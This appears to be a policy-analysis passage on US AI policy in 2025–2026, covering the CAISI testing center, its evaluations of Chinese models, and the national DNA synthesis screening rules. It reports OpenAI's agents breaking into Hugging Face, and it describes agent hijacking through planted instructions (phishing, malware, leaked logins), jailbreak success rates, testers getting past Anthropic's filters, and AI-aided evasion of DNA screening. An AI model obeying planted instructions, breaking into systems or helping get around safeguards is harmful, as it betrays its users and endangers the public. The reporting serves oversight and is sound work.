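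Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day he released the plan. The order lets agencies buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) whose developers follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from distorting answers to suit "dogmas such as DEI", and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user can see them or has asked for them. Trump's examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

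The order shows that the administration still thought AI bias was a problem, but a different kind of bias. Biden's officials worried mostly about unintended discrimination. Trump's main concern was that developers might deliberately push a model toward progressive views. The plan calls this "top-down ideological bias", and the order's ban applies to judgments that developers "intentionally encode". The tenant-screening program that nobody meant to be unfair would mostly fall outside both the plan's description and the order's ban, even if it used a language model. Withers pointed out in CNAS's commentary that a model may also pick up ideological leanings from its training data without any developer intending it.

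The order gives agencies a means of enforcement. The White House budget office had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write guidance. After that, new federal contracts for language models would have to include the two principles, and a vendor that broke them and failed to fix the problem would pay for the removal of its system. Vendors could also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work when it is not buying them.

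The budget office had to make exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate", so an intelligence agency might buy a model that broke the rules on ideology. Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noticed that the three orders Trump issued with the plan were all about promoting AI, and that none dealt with the plan's security proposals. So in July 2025, a vendor risked more by giving the government a politically slanted chatbot than by declining to have its model tested for whether it could help with bioweapons.

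The plan treated other present harms unevenly. The officials wanted the Federal Trade Commission to review its Biden-era investigations, and where appropriate its settled cases, so that legal theories did not "unduly burden AI innovation". That would weaken one of the main agencies protecting consumers. But the officials also wanted the Labor Department to study job losses from AI and pay for rapid retraining. They proposed standards for detecting faked evidence in court and praised a new law against sexual deepfakes. Those harms were not associated with diversity programs, and First Lady Melania Trump had campaigned for the deepfake law.

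### What the companies had asked for

The White House science office invited public comments on the plan by 15 March 2025. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, counted 10,068 submissions. The AI companies used the administration's vocabulary. OpenAI (2025) opened with a quotation from Trump's January order on American dominance, and Anthropic (2025) promised to help "maintain and strengthen America's dominance and leadership". Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported that China was a central theme for OpenAI.

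OpenAI asked for "freedom to innovate". According to Carvão's blog post *From safety to secure innovation*, it also suggested "reimagining" AISI as a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government". Lutnick's description of CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" closely resembles this proposal, but the idea wasn't entirely OpenAI's, because Biden had already made AISI the main contact for developers in October 2024. OpenAI's request added a link between national security and economic competitiveness, and Lutnick gave CAISI duties in both fields.

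The company did less well on state laws. It argued that a patchwork of them would hold back progress and give China an advantage, according to Verdict. Shortly before the plan appeared, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The officials then settled for steering AI-related federal funds away from states with "burdensome" rules and accepted that states could pass "prudent" ones. Bullock doubted that this would have much effect, since he could find no significant source of such funds. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the threat of losing funds would grow as the government spent more on AI.

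Anthropic wanted the government to be more involved in testing. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company called for tighter chip export controls and federal oversight of tests related to national security. In a summary of its proposals, Anthropic said it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, so it had reason to press for tests soon.

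Anthropic got the tests, but on a voluntary basis. It also got part of what it wanted on exports, since the plan proposes controls on more parts of chip-making machines and suggests using features in the chips to check their location. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the stronger testing but called strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development "crucial next steps". At least one leading company would therefore have accepted more disclosure than the administration was willing to require. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also found the plan light on transparency from American developers.

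Google's submission was mostly about commercial conditions. The company asked for more energy for data centers, copyright rules that would let developers train models on public material, and export controls that didn't handicap American firms. The officials devoted a third of the plan to data centers, power and chips, but included no section on copyright.

Google also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. In its own comment, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described its work as managing "the most significant national security and public safety risks" of frontier models. Leading developers therefore had their own program for risks that the government decided to keep testing for, so it was easy for them to cooperate, and officials would meet little resistance from the industry on this point.

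Companies outside that group had different concerns. IBM (2025) wanted a "permissive regulatory regime". The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, asked the government to use open models and formally establish a national pool of research computing. The plan favors open models and would build up the research pool, but it lets each developer decide whether to release its model openly.

Civil-society groups got much less. Carvão and colleagues count nearly 94% of the groups' submissions as focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, including ways for people to get redress. Little of the plan answers those requests. By the same count, 41% of submissions from large technology companies, less than half, favored "accelerationism", which means faster development with few restraints. Neither figure measures public opinion, because the commenters chose to write in and the article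 does not explain how the submissions were sorted.

### The dispute over the renaming

Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former IBM executive, was fairly positive at first. The day after Lutnick's announcement, he wrote in *From safety to secure innovation* that CAISI kept some of AISI's core objectives, and he called the closer work with industry reassuring. He questioned whether security would be enough. He took security to mean technical and operational matters, while safety could extend to AI's effects on society.

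A month later, Carvão and two Harvard students were much more critical. They saw the new name as marking a shift from reducing long-term risk, with accountability to the public, toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, took almost the opposite view. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also called the office's primary role "more or less the same".

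Carson's reading fits the parts of Lutnick's statement on voluntary agreements, unclassified tests and cooperation with security agencies. The AI Action Plan strengthened Carson's case in July by naming CAISI to lead tests for CBRNE and cyber risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan, a lot for an office whose survival had been in doubt until June. Judging by the tests it published in 2024, the office's work changed little.

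Carvão's reading fits other passages better: the duty to oppose foreign regulation, the comparisons with Chinese systems, the instruction to NIST on misinformation and diversity, and Lutnick's attack on regulation. It also fits the omission of autonomy from Lutnick's list. Carvão had a weaker case when he feared the government would abandon long-term safety research, because three weeks after his July article the plan recommended a program on interpretability and control. He also compared CAISI with what AISI's leaders had said they would do, and the change looks smaller when CAISI is compared with AISI's tests.

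Carson's claim about bipartisan support is harder to check from these documents, because neither Lutnick nor the AI Action Plan gave it as a reason for keeping the center. Axios reported that both Republicans and Democrats considered the institute important. But Carson led a group that wanted the office to survive, and telling a new administration that both parties supported it was a sensible way to protect it. His statement is better evidence that the center had allies than of why Lutnick kept it.

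Carvão wanted Congress to establish CAISI permanently, with funding and a mission written into law. Carson also wanted Congress to act, by giving the center enough resources and authority. No such law existed in July 2025. Lutnick had changed the center's name and duties with a press release, and a later secretary could do the same.

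## What the center tested, and with what resources

The AI Action Plan gave the center, by then called CAISI, two main testing jobs: checking American models for weapons and cyber risks, and comparing Chinese models with American ones. The center has published much more on the second job, and most of its work on American models has stayed private. Its first report on a Chinese developer covered DeepSeek and came out on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan. Four more reports on Chinese models followed by the end of July 2026.

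### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. CAISI tested three of them (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) against Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, but CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

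The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest, V3.1, on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. They come from a list that CAISI published in December 2025 with results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Chinese model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
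|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is fair for hacking, but in science and mathematics it depends on which American model is compared. DeepSeek's V3.1 narrowly beat Opus 4 on GPQA and beat it by a wider margin on SMT 2025. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download, on six of the eight benchmarks in the December list.

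CAISI also compared costs and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini. iHLS noted that CAISI matched the models by performance rather than size. That makes sense for a customer who only wants a given result as cheaply as possible, but a comparison with one American model doesn't show that American models in general are cheaper.

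The security tests covered two kinds of attack. In the first, called agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. NIST's announcement gives this ratio but not how often the agents failed.

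The second kind was jailbreaking. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result bears most directly on misuse, because a jailbroken model can endanger people who have never used it, while a hijacked agent mainly endangers its owner. But a response isn't necessarily useful, and the announcement doesn't break the requests down by subject, so there are no separate results for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

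For the censorship test, CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Together, cost, censorship, adoption and general capability took up more of the announcement than misuse did. Lutnick drew both commercial and security conclusions, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

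### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and GLM

The next two reports focused even more on competition. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The model was heavily censored in Chinese, with answers that agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. It also counted downloads, which in the first month were a tenth of R1's. It reported no tests of the model's safeguards.

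On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, only one of which tested hacking. V4 solved an estimated 32% of the hacking tasks, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main finding was that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To estimate such a lag, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model succeeds with probability

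pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, and looks for the American model closest to the Chinese one. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task. V4 was closest to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

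The estimated gap depends on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it used some tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on and says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. CAISI also published a result unfavorable to American companies. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price and performance, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's staff reported that the American cost advantage Lutnick's department had announced in September had mostly gone.

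The reports of July 2026 dealt much more with misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it trailed American models by less in hacking. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

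GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, yet it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack but stated no such purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone build a weapon. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although it withstood attacks tailored to it less well than the closed American models did.

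CAISI compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights, with no extra filters, but tested the American models with the filters that their developers run alongside them. This reflects how people use the two kinds of model, though a company that deployed GLM-5.2 could add filters of its own. A criminal could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so CAISI treated its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it.

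*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released later that month, covered only hacking. The two offices tested Moonshot's newest model shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and was built with a route through it, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

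| Models and date of report | Misuse and security | Competition and censorship |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Hacking ability, hijacking, jailbreaking | General ability, cost, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Two of eight benchmarks, both on hacking | Six benchmarks, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | One of nine benchmarks, on hacking | Eight benchmarks, cost |
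| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Two of nine benchmarks, hijacking, safeguards for hacking and biology | Seven benchmarks, the company's finances |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The whole report, all on hacking | Only the comparison with American models |

Hacking is the only risk from Lutnick's list that appears in all five reports. Biology has one short section, and no report has a separate test for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. NNSA handles the nuclear work. CAISI also reported no test of whether a Chinese model would act against its operator's intentions.

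Misuse and competition overlap more than the table suggests. Under the Action Plan, officials test American models partly to learn what adversaries will soon have. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 trailed American models by about eight months in general ability, and that GLM-5.2 trailed them by about four months in hacking. After a lag of that length, anyone could download a comparable model, including criminals with no connection to China. Officials had justified these estimates as a way to track competition, but they also indicate how long defenders have to prepare.

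### Tests of American models

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described joint work with CAISI. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic had given CAISI and UK AISI early access to filters meant to stop its models from answering dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters, and Anthropic strengthened them. So a private test could make a model safer even though the developer had no duty to act on the result.

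CAISI expanded this work in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Google and xAI had said nothing in 2025 about government access to their models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce, which Biden's officials set up. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

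According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which testers need because they learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. The total is hard to interpret. It seems to include tests done both before and after release, and it may include evaluations from the Biden years and several of the same model. NIST didn't list the models or say how many tests were about weapons. Still, the total is many times the number of reports the center had published, so anyone judging its work from those reports alone would miss most of it.

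CAISI did publish a few results for American models in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. For comparison, the report included scores for GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with some of their safeguards switched off. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring. It scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, far above GLM-5.2.

The companies' documents suggest a smaller role for CAISI than for its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may just have stayed confidential. Some difference in output would not be surprising, given the gap in resources.

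### Money and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer had written earlier in the year that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The estimates differ mostly because CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for technology projects. Transformer included half of the loan, for a total of about $15 million in 2026, while the Associated Press counted only the money from Congress.

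Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, so the two outlets had nearly the same British budget in mind. Rounding, exchange rates or different financial years could explain the difference. Transformer's ratio is more accurate for a single year's spending power, but the ratio of one to eight better describes what the center can rely on, because the loan runs out.

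Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, though it gave no headcount for either office. The budget gap was proportionally larger than the staffing gap, so the British institute had more to spend per employee.

CAISI had well-regarded experts. The office had dropped "safety" from its name but still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. According to Transformer, however, the center lacked influence. It appears to have tested Mythos days before the government restricted access to the model in 2026, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Members of Congress drafted bills to give the center more money and establish it in law, but for the time being its position depended on the White House and the Commerce Secretary.

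### Directors, publication and the move toward the White House

That position became less secure in April 2026, when the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. Chris Fall was director by the May agreements. According to the Associated Press, Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also became the center's acting director.

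Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the center with him: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told the news site The Information about the invitation, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

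In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI security, which gave the NSA and other agencies a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Officials worried that people might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given another group work that CAISI was already doing.

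There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can attack, or of where its safeguards fail, could help an attacker. But CAISI had published its earlier results mostly as scores and general findings, and outside researchers lost a check on what companies claim about their own products.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June to ask that CAISI resume publishing its research. He supported the NSA's work but wanted CAISI to continue alongside it, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings helped American developers and researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, but he did not mention consumers harmed by American models.

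The halt was not complete, as CAISI still published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so CAISI can't have released this version before then. The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. Budd's letter may have helped, but nothing in either report confirms it, and officials may never have meant to keep results on foreign models secret. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing, and in November the AP still described publication as stopped.

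The July reports fit the adversary framing closely, because the center could publish a weakness in a Chinese model while keeping its reviews of American models private. Confidentiality may also explain the difference, since American companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the government published the results, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it. But CAISI had published its findings on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 without losing OpenAI's cooperation, and the company was calling for a stronger CAISI just before the halt.

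The center was renamed again after Trump signed an order on 29 September adopting "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Current systems, he said in a passage quoted in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". By the next day, NIST's main web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one followed a government-wide change of vocabulary and came with no known change in the office's duties.

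Changes in the center's supervision mattered more. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press cited two unnamed former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent director.

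Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter, and therefore a secret one, sidelined consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The AI center's published tests had left out those subjects since 2024, well before any move toward the White House, but outsiders could see what it was testing until June 2026.

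Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Transformer's account of the Mythos decision partly supports this view, since good technical work had little influence when people elsewhere made the decision. But one of the center's new supervisors would be Cairncross, who had helped stop the center from publishing.

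## Biological and nuclear risk outside the center

The center has published little on biology and no separate tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the government kept working on all four, much of the evidence has to come from other agencies, whose record is fullest for biology.

### The order on biological research

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It mainly concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a virus or another biological agent in ways that can make it more dangerous. In the order, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing such work with too little oversight. Covid-19 had made the subject politically important. Some lawmakers claim that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and Trump has blamed reckless experiments for the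 pandemic. Some people on the right were therefore concerned about biological risk for reasons unrelated to AI.

In the same order, Trump reopened a policy that came from Biden's AI order. Biden had told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to draw up a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published on 29 April 2024, presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in synthetic biology. The revocation of January 2025 cancelled Biden's instruction but not the framework. Trump now gave OSTP's director 90 days to revise or replace it, in coordination with the national security adviser and other agencies. He wanted what the White House called "a commonsense approach". DNA screening had moved from AI policy to laboratory safety, although the AI Action Plan connected it with AI again in July.

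The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, welcomed the promise of stronger screening. NTI's *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* places the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition" of guarding against biological catastrophe, but warns that other parts threatened research the country needs to prepare for pandemics.

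### How DNA screening works

Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a supplier the sequence as a text file, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from such material, so the supplier is in a good position to stop a dangerous order. Jason Gammack, who works for one of these companies, describes the usual checks in Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*:

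1. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use.
3. It then decides whether to make the DNA.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a researcher could copy the published genetic sequence for a smallpox protein and order the DNA online. A vaccine laboratory might have a good reason to do that, so the supplier has to check the customer as well as the sequence.

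Checks on DNA orders matter for AI risk because a person following a chatbot's advice still needs physical material, which a supplier can refuse to provide. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Answering questions is easier than doing the work by hand, so this doesn't prove that an amateur could make a virus. But if lack of knowledge stops fewer people, controlling the materials becomes more important.

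AI could also make the checks less reliable. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles a known threat, or help someone split a design into parts that each look harmless.

For years the government only advised suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the voluntary guidance to 2010 and credits Biden's AI order with making it a condition of federal funding. Under the 2024 framework, recipients of federal life sciences research funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department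 page. Suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adds that manufacturers were supposed to build screening into the benchtop machines, and that the definition of a dangerous sequence was due to change on 13 October 2026.

### A deadline missed by fifteen months

The 90-day deadline in Trump's order passed on 3 August 2025, and OSTP had issued nothing. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the order for creating uncertainty instead of stronger oversight. In June 2026, Democratic senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP that, more than 400 days after the order, it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for an answer by 17 July (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

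It was also hard to tell whether the old framework still applied. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" it, while the health department's page said only that agencies would revise or replace it. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, published on 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) still expected a change to take effect on 13 October that would require suppliers to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it. Ram's account and the department's wording suggest that the framework was still formally in effect, but that Washington had given so little direction that a supplier could reasonably have doubted it.

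The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes rules that are stricter than Biden's in several ways. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers", which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with NIST-verified software. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA synthesis machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

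NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to get disguised orders past the screeners. The health department will work with the Agriculture Department to publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people who take public money.

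None of these duties was fully in force at the end of 2026. Agencies will phase them in over 340 days, ending in October 2027. They apply only to federally funded buyers, so a private company or an individual can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market, and members of both parties have introduced bills to do so.

Three specialists see other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure NIST would get the money for so much work in so short a time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University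 noted that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories.

Esvelt's objection is probably the most serious, because even strong supporters of screening accept much of it. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, celebrated the policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). But it conceded that screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself, because of new ways to assemble genomes from short fragments. It also warned that AI agents may get around many current screening methods unless developers improve those methods.

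### Why screening became stricter

Biden's other binding measure on weapons risks, the reporting duty for AI developers, disappeared on Trump's first day. DNA screening returned in a tougher form, in large part because industry supported it. Responsible DNA suppliers already paid for checks and lost orders to competitors that skipped them, so a common rule would help them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter, published in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), that called for mandatory screening. They had little to lose by signing, since, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. The government also relied on its power to attach conditions to grants, which is less contentious than using a defense law to compel private companies.

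*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. These factors explain well why the policy survived, but they explain the timing less well. Both parties had cared about biological weapons for decades, yet OSTP missed its deadline by fifteen months. According to ChinaTalk, the administration largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity after the May 2025 order. ChinaTalk also says that AI incidents in 2026, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, made officials take the risks of frontier models more seriously. Those incidents may have helped revive the policy, though the break-in did not involve biology.

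The adversary framing explains even less of this case. The new rules concern American laboratories and would apply equally if China had no biotechnology industry. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which proposed that the two governments cooperate on screening. Hopkins suggests that access to American customers could persuade foreign suppliers to adopt the rules without a treaty.

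The other policy that came from the May 2025 order does address foreign rivals. Trump had given OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the rules on dangerous pathogen research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy appeared in July 2026, about ten months late. It stops federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) found that it is much less strict about AI. Scientists with federal grants may still use software to design new biological agents, as long as they don't plan to make a dangerous one and no "entity of concern" is involved. OSTP will bring agencies together to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

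### An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention

At the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump unexpectedly called on every country to stop developing biological weapons (The Washington Times, 2025). He said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system".

The convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no system for checking whether governments comply. Checking is difficult because a factory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons. An AI system might, for example, compare a country's official declarations with its equipment purchases and its scientists' publications. Inspectors would still have to work out what a suspicious pattern meant, and governments would have to agree on what data the system could use. Trump didn't explain how his version would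 work.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Washington had opposed verification for more than two decades, so the speech seemed to promise a large change of position. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December, treated the speech as a political opening for the treaty. The Trench was much more skeptical a month later. A president's public commitment can help diplomats who want verification, but a system would also need a design, money and the agreement of other members.

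Even a successful system would do little about the danger that the center tests for, because the convention binds governments and the center's tests also cover individuals who might use a commercial model to make a weapon. Trump was proposing AI as a tool for arms control, so the speech is weak evidence that his administration was working on the risks of AI models themselves.

### Nuclear knowledge and the Claude classifier

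NNSA leads on nuclear risk because it holds the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answers. A company can't freely collect that knowledge, because American law restricts information about weapon design even when a private person produces it. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that the sensitivity of the information makes testing models for nuclear risk "challenging for a private company acting alone".

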